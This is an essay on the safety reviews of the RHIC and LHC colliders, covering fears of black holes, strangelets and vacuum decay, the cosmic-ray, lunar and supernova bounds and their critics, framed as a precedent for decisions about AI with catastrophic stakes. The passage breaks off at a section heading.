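# The Large Hadron Collider safety review as a precedent for decisions about AI with extreme stakes

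## What was feared and how the controversy unfolded

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a particle accelerator in a ring-shaped tunnel under the border between France and Switzerland. CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, built it and sent the first beams around it in September 2008. In the years before, a small number of critics argued that its collisions might create something that could destroy the Earth. CERN twice commissioned physicists to examine the possibility, and both groups found no danger. Philosophers and risk analysts then asked how much to trust an argument that such a risk is near zero.

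The dispute matters beyond physics because the worst imagined outcome of running the collider was the death of everyone. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, a law-review article on the controversy, expected courts to face similar cases and listed artificially intelligent machines among the technologies that might lead to them. AI companies and governments now make decisions with similarly high stakes, and many experts put the risk from AI far above the figures that physicists and risk analysts discussed for the collider.

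### What a collider does

A collider accelerates two beams of particles in opposite directions and makes them collide head-on. Some of the energy of each collision turns into new particles, most of which decay almost at once, and detectors around the collision point record what flies out. Physicists measure collision energy in electronvolts. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it crosses a potential difference of one volt, and a teraelectronvolt (TeV) is a trillion electronvolts.

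CERN designed the LHC to accelerate each proton to 7 TeV, for a collision energy of 14 TeV. That was seven times the energy of the nearest rival, the Tevatron near Chicago. For part of each year the machine collides lead nuclei instead, at a design energy of about 2.8 TeV for every proton or neutron in the nucleus. At the design rate, about a billion proton collisions occur each second inside each of the two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS.

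*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compared the energy of one collision to that of two colliding mosquitos. The collider is unusual because it packs that energy into a very small space, which exotic effects require. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 1999) made the same point about RHIC, an earlier collider, noting that if total energy were the right measure of danger, hitting a fastball would be riskier than any accelerator experiment. CERN designed the LHC to bring single quarks and other constituents of matter together at higher energies than any collider before it. RHIC, which collides heavy nuclei, set no such record, but it was new in how many quarks collide at once and in the larger volume over which they reach high energy densities. The safety question tends to return when a collider goes beyond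 earlier ones in either way.

### The three feared products

The best-known fear concerned microscopic black holes. A black hole is a region in which gravity is so strong that nothing inside can get out, light included. Any mass will form one if something squeezes it tightly enough. The radius to which it must shrink is

R = 2GM/c²

where M is the mass, G is Newton's gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. The energy of a 14 TeV collision corresponds to a mass of about 2.5 × 10⁻²³ kilograms, which gives a radius of roughly 4 × 10⁻⁵⁰ metres. A proton is more than thirty powers of ten larger. No collider comes anywhere near that degree of compression, so under Einstein's theory of gravity, in the three dimensions of space that we see, the LHC cannot make a black hole. The fear depended on gravity being far stronger at short distances than this formula implies. In that case a collision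 might produce a black hole much smaller than an atom, and the critics worried that it would settle inside the Earth, swallow the matter around it and grow.

Most physicists expected any such object to vanish before it could swallow anything, because of Hawking radiation, which Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974. In quantum theory, pairs of particles and antiparticles form near the edge of a black hole. One member of a pair can fall in while the other escapes, and the escaping particles carry energy away, so the black hole loses mass. The temperature of an ordinary black hole is inversely proportional to its mass. One as heavy as a star is extremely cold and loses almost nothing, while a very light one is so hot that it evaporates almost at once. When Ellis and colleagues wrote in 2008, physicists broadly agreed that the effect was real, but no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect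 it directly.

The second fear was strangelets, hypothetical small lumps of matter that contain many strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. Some theorists have speculated that such matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. If so, ordinary matter could release energy by turning into it. A negatively charged strangelet would attract the positively charged nuclei around it, absorb them and grow, whereas a positively charged one would repel them and do no harm. The astronomer Martin Rees described the Earth ending up as an inert, extremely dense sphere about a hundred metres across. The fear concerned collisions between heavy nuclei such as gold or lead, which bring hundreds of quarks together at once.

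The remaining scenario would extend beyond the Earth. Physicists treat empty space, the vacuum, as a medium that can exist in different states, somewhat as water can be liquid or ice. Our vacuum might be only temporarily stable, like water that stays liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it. If so, a violent enough collision might create a small bubble of lower-energy vacuum, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Piet Hut and Martin Rees examined this possibility in 1983, long before the public controversy, and answered it by counting the natural collisions that cosmic rays (particles from space) have already caused.

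Critics later added other scenarios, including magnetic monopoles that would break up protons and an explosion of the liquid helium that cools the LHC's magnets. Black holes and strangelets received most of the attention.

### An earlier calculation at Los Alamos

Physicists had faced a similar question before. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the reaction might then spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, soon concluded that this could not happen. A 1946 Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller argued that the burning gas would lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could supply it. The three still called further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex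 and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, who had directed the wartime laboratory in Chicago. By her account, Compton had been willing to go ahead with the bomb only if the chance of destroying the Earth was below about three in a million, and the calculations came out slightly under that limit. Bethe thought the figure was invented. In his view, the physics had ruled out ignition and nobody had calculated a probability. The story is poor evidence of how the bomb's designers reasoned, but it is a rare example of a stated limit for a risk of this size.

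Compton's figure also serves to show how risk analysts compare such risks. The expected deaths from an activity are the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a chance of three in a million of killing them all comes to

0.000003 × 2,300,000,000 = 6,900 expected deaths.

An accident certain to kill 6,900 people has the same expected death toll. A probability that sounds negligible can therefore mean a large expected loss when all of humanity is at stake.

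### The alarm over RHIC

The public controversy began in 1999 with a different machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which collides gold nuclei. In its July issue, *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner, a reader with training in nuclear physics, who asked whether RHIC might create black holes. The magazine invited a reply from Frank Wilczek, a theorist who later won a Nobel Prize. As Johnson recounts, Wilczek dismissed the black holes but mentioned strangelets as a speculative yet respectable possibility, adding that a strangelet disaster was not plausible. Newspapers reported the possibility anyway, and by the end of the month Brookhaven's director had asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

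Jaffe and his three colleagues reported in September. They considered black holes, a change of vacuum and strangelets, and judged all three "firmly excluded by compelling arguments based on well-established physical laws". They saw no reason to delay the machine. Their case for safety rested on confidence in the physics. They said they had not tried to decide how large a probability of disaster would be acceptable, or to weigh that probability against the severity of the outcome.

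In the same months, three theorists at CERN wrote a second study, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999), which concluded that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt". They conceded that strangelets were harder to dismiss than black holes or a change of vacuum, because strangelets are a hypothetical and poorly understood form of nuclear matter. Someone could always invent a special assumption to defeat the safety argument, but they thought it would have to be extremely contrived. Press interest faded after the two studies, and RHIC started up in 2000.

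Of the three fears, the one about black holes had seemed the easiest to dismiss. Jaffe and colleagues had estimated that in a RHIC collision, gravity's classical effects would be 10⁻²² times as strong as the nuclear force, and its quantum effects 10⁻³⁴ times as strong. Because these numbers were so small, they saw no point in refining the rough estimate. According to Johnson, they also called it a pipe dream that any accelerator in the foreseeable future could do better. Their calculation assumed that space has three dimensions.

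### The 2001 papers on extra dimensions

Within two years that assumption was in question. Physicists had long puzzled over why gravity is so much weaker than the other forces. One proposed answer is that space has extra dimensions, too small for us to notice, into which only gravity spreads. Gravity would then be strong at distances smaller than the extra dimensions, and look weak at ordinary distances only because the extra dimensions dilute it. In conventional theory, gravity between colliding particles becomes strong only at the Planck scale, an energy of about 10¹⁶ TeV, which no collider could ever approach. With extra dimensions of the right size, that threshold could drop to about 1 TeV.

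Giddings and Thomas, in *High Energy Colliders as Black Hole Factories* (2001), worked out what this would mean for the LHC. When protons collide, the collisions occur between the quarks and gluons inside them. If two of these particles pass each other at a distance smaller than the black hole radius for their combined energy, they end up inside a horizon and a black hole forms. To a first approximation, the target area is therefore that of a disc with this radius, πr². With a threshold of 1 TeV and six extra dimensions, the radius r for a 5 TeV black hole is somewhat under 10⁻¹⁸ metres, which is about a thousandth of the size of a proton but more than 10³⁰ times the radius under ordinary gravity.

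On those assumptions, Giddings and Thomas calculated that the LHC would make black holes heavier than 5 TeV about once a second and ones heavier than 10 TeV about three times a day. In *Black Holes at the LHC* (2001), Dimopoulos and Landsberg independently reached a similar figure of about one black hole a second, or more than ten million a year.

Both pairs of theorists treated this as an opportunity. They expected each black hole to evaporate by Hawking radiation in a burst of energetic particles that would be easy to detect and would provide the first experimental test of Hawking's prediction. The lifetimes Giddings and Thomas estimated for a 5 TeV black hole work out at around 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Extra dimensions were, and remain, speculative. But the reassurance given in 1999 was that no foreseeable accelerator could make a black hole, and now reputable physicists had described conditions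 under which the next accelerator would make them constantly.

### CERN's two reports

CERN had meanwhile asked a panel of six physicists, the LHC Safety Study Group, to examine the dangers of the new machine, and their report appeared in 2003. According to Johnson, the panel accepted that the LHC would produce black holes if the new theories were right, but argued that they would be harmless because they would evaporate. The case for safety from black holes now rested on Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed.

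That reliance soon became awkward. Also in 2003, the mathematician Adam Helfer argued that the prediction of Hawking radiation rests on dubious assumptions and that physicists should take the possibility of non-radiating small black holes seriously, but few did. In 2004, William Unruh, whose work had helped persuade physicists that black holes radiate, and Ralf Schützhold wrote that it remained an open question whether real ones do. Wagner, by now a critic of the LHC as well, cited their paper against CERN. Unruh told the *New York Times* that the critics had missed his point, because physics would have to be very strange for black holes not to evaporate.

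CERN then commissioned a second review from five physicists, the LHC Safety Assessment Group (LSAG), who reported in June 2008. Ellis and colleagues kept the argument from Hawking radiation but no longer relied on it alone. They argued that even a black hole that failed to evaporate would pose no danger, because the Earth and dense stars such as white dwarfs have survived billions of years of cosmic-ray bombardment. They also used measurements from RHIC to argue that the LHC would be less likely than RHIC to make strangelets, if strangelets exist. As in the 2003 review, the conclusion was that "there is no basis for any conceivable threat from the LHC".

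Johnson sees a pattern of retreat, in which physicists present an argument as beyond doubt, quietly drop it when a weakness appears, and put forward the next one with equal conviction. This describes what happened to the 1999 assurance about black holes quite well, but it fits the step from 2003 to 2008 less well, because Ellis and colleagues kept the earlier argument and added others that would hold if it failed. Still, the tone of certainty hardly changed from one report to the next even though the reasons did, and a reader in 2003 could not have known that the argument would need reinforcement within five years.

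The second report came out as opposition was growing. Physics World's *CERN hopes LHC report will dispel doomsday fears* (2008) described it as an attempt to calm the public. Wagner and a colleague, Luis Sancho, had already sued in Hawaii to block the start-up, and other opponents went to court in Europe, but no court stopped it. On 5 September CERN (2008) announced that the report had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and quoted its director-general, Robert Aymar, as saying "any suggestion that it might present a risk is pure fiction". The first beams circulated five days later.

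### What the machine has done since

The first proton collisions followed in November 2009, well below the design energy of 14 TeV. CERN raised the energy in steps, to 7 TeV in 2010, 8 TeV in 2012, 13 TeV in 2015 and 13.6 TeV in 2022, but the LHC has never collided protons at its full design energy.

The LHC made its last collisions for physics on 14 June 2026. According to CERN's *Final collisions, new horizons*, ATLAS and CMS had each received 54 million billion proton collisions by then, about half the number that Ellis and colleagues had assumed for the lifetime of the experiments. The LHC had also produced some 300 billion collisions between heavy nuclei, more than the 200 billion that the 1999 panel had assumed for RHIC's first ten years. CERN switched the machine off on 29 June to begin a four-year upgrade. Its successor in the same tunnel, the High-Luminosity LHC, should start in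 2030 and is meant to produce collisions at up to ten times the rate the LHC was designed for.

Physicists have looked hard for microscopic black holes and found none. The two latest searches cover different kinds. A black hole much heavier than the energy at which gravity becomes strong should behave like a small version of an ordinary black hole and evaporate into many energetic particles, spread fairly evenly in all directions. In *A search for microscopic black holes, string balls, and sphalerons*, the CMS Collaboration (2026) looked for such bursts in the 13 TeV collisions of 2016 to 2018. They added up the momentum perpendicular to the beam of everything that came out of each collision and compared the totals with what known processes produce. The results exclude black holes of this kind with masses below a limit of 8.4 to 11.4 TeV, depending on the model, at 95% confidence.

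A black hole close to the threshold should instead break up into just two particles. In *Search for quantum black holes in lepton+jet final states*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2026) searched the 13.6 TeV collisions of 2022 to 2024 for an electron or muon flying out opposite a narrow spray of other particles. In the models that ATLAS tested, raising the collision energy from 13 to 13.6 TeV doubles the production of black holes at a threshold of 6 TeV and increases it about tenfold at 10.5 TeV. The physicists found no significant excess and set limits that reach 9.4 TeV.

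These limits are close to the highest the LHC could test, because the constituents of a proton share its energy and very few pairs of them collide with more than 10 TeV. The forecast of one black hole per second, which assumed that gravity becomes strong at 1 TeV, has failed. Neither search tests Hawking radiation, since both look for decay products and so can detect black holes only if they decay. The searches do provide evidence against an earlier step in the feared chain of events, the production of black holes at the LHC. CERN did not have that evidence in September 2008, so the decision to start the machine had to rest on argument.

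## Cosmic rays, strangelets and what survival proves

The simplest argument that colliders are safe doesn't depend on any theory of black holes or strange matter. Collisions more energetic than the LHC's happen naturally all the time, when cosmic rays strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars. If such collisions could cause a disaster, they should have caused one long ago. Physicists have applied this argument to all the main products people feared, but it is much stronger for some than for others. For strangelets, physicists can use it to put a number on the risk only by making several assumptions, and critics found ways these might fail.

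### Counting natural collisions

When a cosmic ray hits a particle at rest, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. The energy left for making new particles is roughly

E = √(2mc² × W)

where W is the energy of the cosmic ray and mc² is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, about 0.00094 TeV. To match a 14 TeV collision, a cosmic-ray proton therefore needs about 100,000 TeV, or 10¹⁷ electronvolts. The most energetic cosmic rays on record carry about a thousand times more.

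Ellis and colleagues worked out how many cosmic rays above this energy have hit the Earth. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of them arrive per square centimetre per second. The Earth's surface measures about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, and its age of 4.5 billion years is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds. The total is

5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.5 × 10²² impacts.

The LHC safety review assumed a billion collisions a second for ten million seconds a year, or about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of the two largest detectors over the life of the experiments. On these figures, cosmic rays have already put the Earth through the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The Sun, with 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, has been through about a billion. Across the roughly 10²² stars in the visible universe, the total is about 10³¹ programmes, and it grows by 3 × 10¹³ every second.

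The count treats every cosmic ray as a single proton. A heavy nucleus divides its energy among its protons and neutrons, so it needs more total energy to produce an equally violent collision. Ellis and colleagues noted that if all these cosmic rays were nuclei with a total of A protons and neutrons, the count would fall by a factor of about A. Even if every one were an iron nucleus (A = 56), the Earth would have undergone the equivalent of nearly 2,000 LHC programmes.

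### Vacuum decay and the luck of survivors

Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this kind of count in 1983 to assess whether future accelerators might trigger the decay of the vacuum. A bubble of lower-energy vacuum would spread at the speed of light, so any that had formed in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light has had time to reach us, would already have destroyed us. Hut and Rees estimated that about 100,000 collisions with energies above 10⁸ TeV had occurred in that region, and concluded that the chance of an accelerator triggering the decay was negligible.

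Hut explains in *Vacuum Stability* that this result covered collisions between single particles and that he extended it to heavy nuclei in 1984. Jaffe and colleagues updated the figures for RHIC and found that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy had occurred in our past light cone, compared with the 2 × 10¹¹ planned for the machine. Dividing the planned number by the natural one gives a ceiling of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance that RHIC would destroy the vacuum. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and a collision needs two of them, so the ceiling for gold is 10¹⁰ times higher, at 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

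Later theory supports the same conclusion. Strumia (2023) writes in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* that the Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics, seems to make our vacuum unstable. But a collision could trigger the decay only by producing around 1,000 overlapping Higgs bosons, which is so improbable that even the most energetic cosmic rays are safe. Strumia also thinks the usual count of cosmic-ray collisions is far too low, because it covers those in open space but leaves out those at the sources of cosmic rays.

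Arguing from our own survival has a logical difficulty, however. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that observers can only find themselves in a place that is still intact. We would see an intact Earth even if the vacuum decayed in a typical region every 10,000 years and ours had been lucky. This difficulty does not apply to objects whose destruction we would have survived. Astronomers can see other planets, and stars more than ten billion years old, that no black hole or strangelet has consumed. Intact stars do not provide the same evidence against vacuum decay, because we would see it destroy a distant star only at the moment it destroyed us.

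Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid this problem by using the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They argued that if catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less than once in a billion years on average. Because accelerators produce far fewer of the relevant collisions than occur naturally, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year.

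Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the date does not show this. If catastrophes strike at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is just as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that formed early. The argument works only for a catastrophe that would also have ruined the region before the planet existed. Kent thought this invalidated the whole result. His objection weakens the argument less for vacuum decay, which could ruin a region at any time, than for black holes and strangelets, for which old stars provide better evidence anyway.

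### The velocity gap

The cosmic-ray count is also less reassuring for anything that has to settle inside the Earth to do harm. The two beams of a collider carry equal and opposite momentum, so a heavy particle made in a collision may be almost at rest, and the Earth's gravity might hold it. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it produces keeps moving forward. A particle that would be at rest in the LHC would leave the equivalent cosmic-ray impact at almost the speed of light and, if nothing stopped it, cross the Earth in about four hundredths of a second. The Earth might therefore have survived all those impacts only because the dangerous products flew through it.

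How much the difference in speed matters depends on what the collision produces. It doesn't matter for a vacuum bubble, which would expand at the speed of light however fast the particles that set it off were moving. Magnetic monopoles interact so strongly with matter that even fast ones would stop inside the Earth, as would stable black holes with an electric charge. A fast, stable black hole without a charge would pass through, so Ellis and colleagues turned to white dwarfs, which are dense enough to stop it. Strangelets would probably be about as fragile as ordinary nuclei, so a fast one would tend to break up against the nuclei in its path before it could stop.

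### What a strangelet disaster would require

In a paper on the RHIC reviews, Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, divided the strangelet scenario into five conditions:

1. Strange matter is stable.
2. Strangelets with a negative charge are stable or at least long-lived.
3. Collisions between heavy nuclei can make one.
4. It survives the collisions that slow it down.
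5. It then absorbs nuclei and grows without limit.

All five must hold for the Earth to be in danger. According to Kent, physicists generally found the arguments against stability, negative charge and production convincing. But he thought that if a collider did make a negative strangelet, it could plausibly survive and grow.

The case for stable strange matter starts from the exclusion principle, which forbids identical quarks from occupying the same state. In matter made only of up and down quarks, the low-energy states fill up and further quarks must take higher ones. Turning some of them into strange quarks opens up new low-energy states, but strange quarks are heavier, which adds energy. Arnold Bodmer in 1971 and Edward Witten in 1984 suggested that the energy saved might exceed the energy added. Strange matter would then have less energy per baryon (a proton, a neutron or another group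 of three quarks) than iron, the most stable nucleus, which has about 930 MeV (million electronvolts) per baryon. The existence of ordinary nuclei does not refute the idea, because a nucleus could convert only if many of its quarks turned strange almost simultaneously.

Jaffe and colleagues judged stable strange matter unlikely but not impossible, because nobody could solve the theory of quarks at the relevant densities and simple models favoured stability only with unusual parameters. Ellis and colleagues took a similar view in 2008. The idea has more support in recent specialist work. *The properties of strange quark matter and evolution of strange quark stars* (2026) describes most later theoretical studies as finding strange matter more stable than nuclear matter. The model in *Nonstrange and strange quark matter at finite temperature within modified NJL model* (2025) allows both stable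 strange matter and stable quark matter without strange quarks.

If strange matter is stable, every neutron star could in principle turn into a star made of it. Guerrini, Pagliara and colleagues asked how some could avoid this in *Coexistence of strange quark stars and neutron stars* (2026), and found parameters for which a typical neutron star survives the heat of its formation without converting. Physicists who study strange stars have reason to take the hypothesis seriously, so their papers may not reflect opinion in the wider field. Still, the argument that strange matter is unstable now looks like a weaker safeguard than it did in 1999.

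Physicists have looked for strange matter in many places and found none. *Finding strangelets in cosmic rays from HESS J1731-347* (2025) lists the main limits and proposes a new search with gamma-ray telescopes. Between 2006 and 2009 the satellite experiment PAMELA detected no strangelets among cosmic rays with charges from 1 to 8. *Magnetic monopoles* (2026) reports that the underground detector MACRO looked for larger lumps surrounded by electrons, found none, and set a limit of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ per square centimetre per second per steradian (a unit of solid angle) for slow-moving lumps.

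The searches continue partly because such lumps could make up dark matter. In *Strange quark matter as dark matter*, Di Clemente, Casolino and colleagues (2024) revived this proposal of Witten's and argued that lumps of up to about 10¹⁷ grams could exist. *The Dark Matters at ICRC 2025* (2025) describes a network of cameras in Utah that searches the night sky for the lumps' tracks, and a detector approved for installation on the International Space Station.

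Even if strange matter is stable in bulk, a collider could make only a tiny lump of it, and in small lumps the surface adds a lot of energy per baryon. Ellis and colleagues estimate that it adds about 50 MeV per baryon in a lump of 20 baryons and 85 MeV in one of 10. *Sub-stellar Strange Quark Matter Objects* (2026) models the total energy as 1,191 MeV per baryon for a lump of 12 baryons and 1,070 MeV for a lump of 100. Both are far above iron's 930 MeV, so in this model the strangelets a collider might conceivably make would be unstable.

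A dangerous strangelet also needs a negative charge. An up quark has a charge of +2/3, and down and strange quarks have −1/3 each, so a lump with equal numbers of all three would be neutral. Because strange quarks are heavier, there should be fewer of them, which leaves a positive charge. Strong enough forces between the quarks could reverse this, but they would also tend to push the lump apart. Jaffe and colleagues therefore considered a negative charge extremely unlikely. Ellis and colleagues agreed, but conceded that there was no rigorous proof. The strangelets in the 2026 model have a positive charge of about one unit for every ten baryons.

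A positive strangelet would gather electrons and behave like the nucleus of an unusual atom. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that one with 396 baryons and a charge of 6 would fuse with hydrogen at room temperature at a rate of about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ per second. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) describes one exception. Inside the Sun, gravity could overcome the electrical repulsion, so a positive strangelet might grow if it got there, perhaps in a reused detector part aboard a spacecraft. Kent considered the danger small but thought contaminated material should be handled carefully.

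### An ice cube in a furnace

The strongest theoretical evidence for safety is that collisions between heavy nuclei are unlikely to produce strangelets. A strangelet would be a cold object that a few MeV per baryon could break apart, while these collisions reach temperatures equivalent to more than 100 MeV. Jaffe and colleagues repeated a comparison between producing a strangelet this way and making an ice cube in a furnace.

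By 2008 Ellis and colleagues could test this picture against measurements from RHIC. The relative numbers of different particles that emerged from gold collisions closely matched what physicists would expect from a hot gas in equilibrium, at well over a trillion degrees. The match extended to the rare omega baryon, which contains three strange quarks. The same model predicts how quickly the yield of a nucleus falls with its size. Each additional proton or neutron multiplies the yield by about

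exp(−(m − μ)/T)

where m is the energy equivalent of its mass (938 MeV), T is the temperature (165 MeV) and μ measures how far protons and neutrons outnumber their antiparticles. At the LHC μ is close to zero, and the factor is a little over 1/300. For a nucleus of 10 baryons, the suppression is about 3 × 10⁻²⁵, and for one of 20 it is about 10⁻⁴⁹.

Ellis and colleagues estimated that the whole LHC programme would have about a 10⁻¹³ chance of producing even one ordinary nucleus of 10 baryons in this way. Multiplying their stated inputs gives a somewhat larger number, but the difference has no practical importance. They argued that a strangelet of the same size would be even less likely, because it must also contain many strange quarks.

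The formula also explains why the LHC should make fewer strangelets than RHIC, despite its higher energy. At higher energies, the protons and neutrons of the original nuclei spread over a wider range of speeds, so fewer remain in the hot centre. This lowers μ and makes each step up in size less likely, while the temperature hardly changes. In measurements of light nuclei, the factor for each step fell from 1/50 at an older Brookhaven accelerator to about 1/300 at a more energetic one at CERN.

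Other models of production lead to similar results. In the coalescence model, protons, neutrons and strange particles that leave a collision close together may stick together. Jaffe and colleagues started with the production rate for a nucleus of 2 baryons, then multiplied it by 0.02 for each of the 18 more needed to reach 20, and by 0.2 for each of the 22 strange quarks needed for a charge of −1. This gave one such strangelet in about 10⁴⁶ collisions. Only the distillation model could have given much higher rates, because it assumed that a long-lived drop of hot quark matter would gradually shed antimatter partners of the strange quark and keep the strange quarks. But RHIC's data showed that the drop flies apart within about 10⁻²³ seconds and contains few surplus baryons.

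These arguments are persuasive because they rest on particles that experiments have measured. They still assume that strangelets form in much the same way as nuclei, which nobody can check because nobody has seen a strangelet. Direct searches at accelerators are of limited help. STAR, one of RHIC's experiments, set an upper limit of less than one strangelet per million head-on gold collisions, but that does not rule out strangelets among the 200 billion collisions RHIC was to make.

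Growth may be the most plausible step in the scenario, even if production is the least plausible. A negatively charged strangelet that absorbed part of a nucleus would become positive. It could then capture electrons until it was negative again, and absorb more matter. Jaffe and colleagues identified several ways growth might stop, such as the strangelet reaching a stable size with a positive charge, but they knew too little about strange matter to rely on any of them.

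### The survival of the Moon

Jaffe and colleagues also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays that hit the Earth mostly meet the light nuclei of the atmosphere, which are unlikely to make strange matter. The Moon has no atmosphere, and its soil contains iron. Over five billion years, iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei on the Moon about 10²⁸ times with at least the energy of collisions at the older Brookhaven accelerator, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

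To draw a conclusion about RHIC, the reviewers had to decide which lunar collisions were similar enough to count and allow for strangelets that broke up in the lunar soil. Based on a model of how fast strangelets would emerge, they assumed that one made on the Moon was a million times less likely to survive than one made at RHIC. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ planned collisions by the reduced number of lunar collisions gives the bounds below. "Gold" here covers all nuclei with more than 70 protons.

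| Lunar collisions that count as similar to RHIC's | Number in 5 billion years | Number after allowing for break-up | Bound on the chance of disaster at RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 (no bound) |

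Jaffe and colleagues relied most on the lowest figure, because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and saw iron as a reasonable substitute for gold. Kent questioned the substitution. If only collisions between two very heavy nuclei make strangelets, none of the lunar bounds hold, because the Moon has too little gold or lead. He also doubted that anyone could be nearly certain of the assumed speeds and break-up rates.

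Ellis and colleagues later had data relevant to some of these doubts. RHIC had collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the same furnace model fit the results. The particle speeds measured at RHIC were also consistent with the earlier assumption. This strengthens the lunar argument, but the measurements are of known particles, so they cannot establish how a strangelet would behave.

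### The supernova bound

In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz considered the worst case for the lunar argument. If strangelets always emerged at rest midway between the colliding nuclei, those made at RHIC would be slow enough to survive, while those made on the Moon would move fast and break up. They therefore looked at rare collisions in space in which two cosmic rays of similar energy meet almost head-on, as the beams of a collider do.

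If a collision between two very heavy nuclei has a chance p of making a slow, dangerous strangelet, such collisions would have left about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy over ten billion years. A star like the Sun forms from gas that once filled about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so it would contain 10¹⁶ × p strangelets on average. Each contaminated star would eventually turn into strange matter and release at least as much energy as a supernova. In a galaxy of 25 billion stars, this would add about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p explosions a year.

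Astronomers observe at most about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and Dar, De Rújula and Heinz reasoned that astronomers could not have missed an extra 50%. p must therefore be below 10⁻¹⁹, which puts the chance of disaster over RHIC's ten years below 2 × 10⁻⁸. If strangelets consume stars very slowly, the bound on that chance rises to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

The calculation assumes that strangelets moving at less than a tenth of the speed of light survive, and that they last until a star forms around them. Kent found possible flaws in both assumptions. The safe speed might be lower, and because the bound depends on the cube of that speed, halving it makes the bound eight times weaker. A strangelet that lasted between a microsecond and a million years could destroy the Earth but would usually decay in space before it reached a star. A strangelet might also turn into something harmless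 when it absorbed hydrogen, the main ingredient of interstellar gas, but not when it absorbed the heavier nuclei around a collider.

The lunar and supernova bounds partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The lunar bound holds even if strangelets have limited lifetimes, because a strangelet on the Moon would have as much time to start growing as one at RHIC. The supernova bound holds even if all strangelets are produced at rest relative to the collision's center of mass. But both bounds fail if only very heavy nuclei can make strangelets and those strangelets eventually decay. Jaffe and colleagues called the short-lifetime scenario highly contrived, but accepted that worst-case assumptions left "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk.

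### Why a bound is not an estimate

All these figures are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. Suppose N natural collisions have occurred and each had a chance p of causing a visible disaster. The chance that none did is about e^(−Np). If p is 1/N, this chance is 37%, so survival would be no surprise. If p is 3/N, it is 5%, and we can reject that value with 95% confidence. Survival is therefore evidence against values of p well above 1/N, but we cannot use it to distinguish between the smaller values, including zero.

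Jaffe and colleagues set their lunar bounds at the point where p is 1/N. Kent observed in a note added in 2015 that the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving even if the risk had been as high as the bounds allowed. Requiring 95% confidence would make each bound about three times weaker.

The same reasoning applies to the LHC. Cosmic rays have caused as many collisions on Earth as 100,000 LHC programmes would, without a disaster. If we ignore the velocity gap and survivorship bias, this puts the chance of disaster per programme below about 3 in 100,000. If we count collisions on all the stars in the visible universe, the upper limit falls to about 3 × 10⁻³¹. The limit falls only because the second calculation includes more collisions, not because the LHC is any safer.

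An upper bound on risk can also rise without any increase in danger. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz noted that their safety margin would be about 50,000 times smaller for heavy-ion collisions at the LHC, because cosmic rays with the matching energy are much rarer. Multiplying their RHIC bound by that factor gives a bound of about one in a thousand. They advised finding stronger limits or relying more on the physics of the collisions. Ellis and colleagues relied on the physics, using RHIC's particle yields.

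Kent argued that when an upper bound on the risk is the only evidence of safety, we should ask whether we would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound. Whether the RHIC figures pass that test depends on how small a risk is acceptable. The figures also mean little unless we are at least as confident in the assumptions behind them as the figures require. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) extended this point to scientific risk estimates in general.

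Jaffe and colleagues replied that a loophole in the bounds does not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely, and that their case rested mainly on theory. That is a fair defence of their conclusion, but Kent pointed out that the theory and the bounds are not fully independent, because the bounds also depend on theoretical assumptions. If strange matter behaves differently from what physicists expect, the theory and the bounds could both be wrong.

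## Black holes and the use of several independent arguments

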